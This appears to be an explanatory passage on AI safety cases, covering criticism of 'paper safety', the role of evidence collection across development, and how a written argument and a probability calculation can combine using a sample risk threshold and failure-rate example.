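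Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, defend safety cases but criticise how AI researchers have used them. They warn against "paper safety", meaning documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk, from the start of development until the system is retired. They also object to separate safety cases for parts of the process, such as pretraining, because this obscures how the parts affect one another. Assessing capabilities and safeguards separately has the same weakness.

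A developer can use both a written argument and a calculation. In a sample safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and an argument can't establish that a system meets such a limit without estimating probabilities. In the running example, the developer would state in the written argument that the 5% failure rate comes from tests on a model it believes to be harmless. It would then show by calculation that the release is acceptable only if the rate stays at or below 10% when that belief is wrong.
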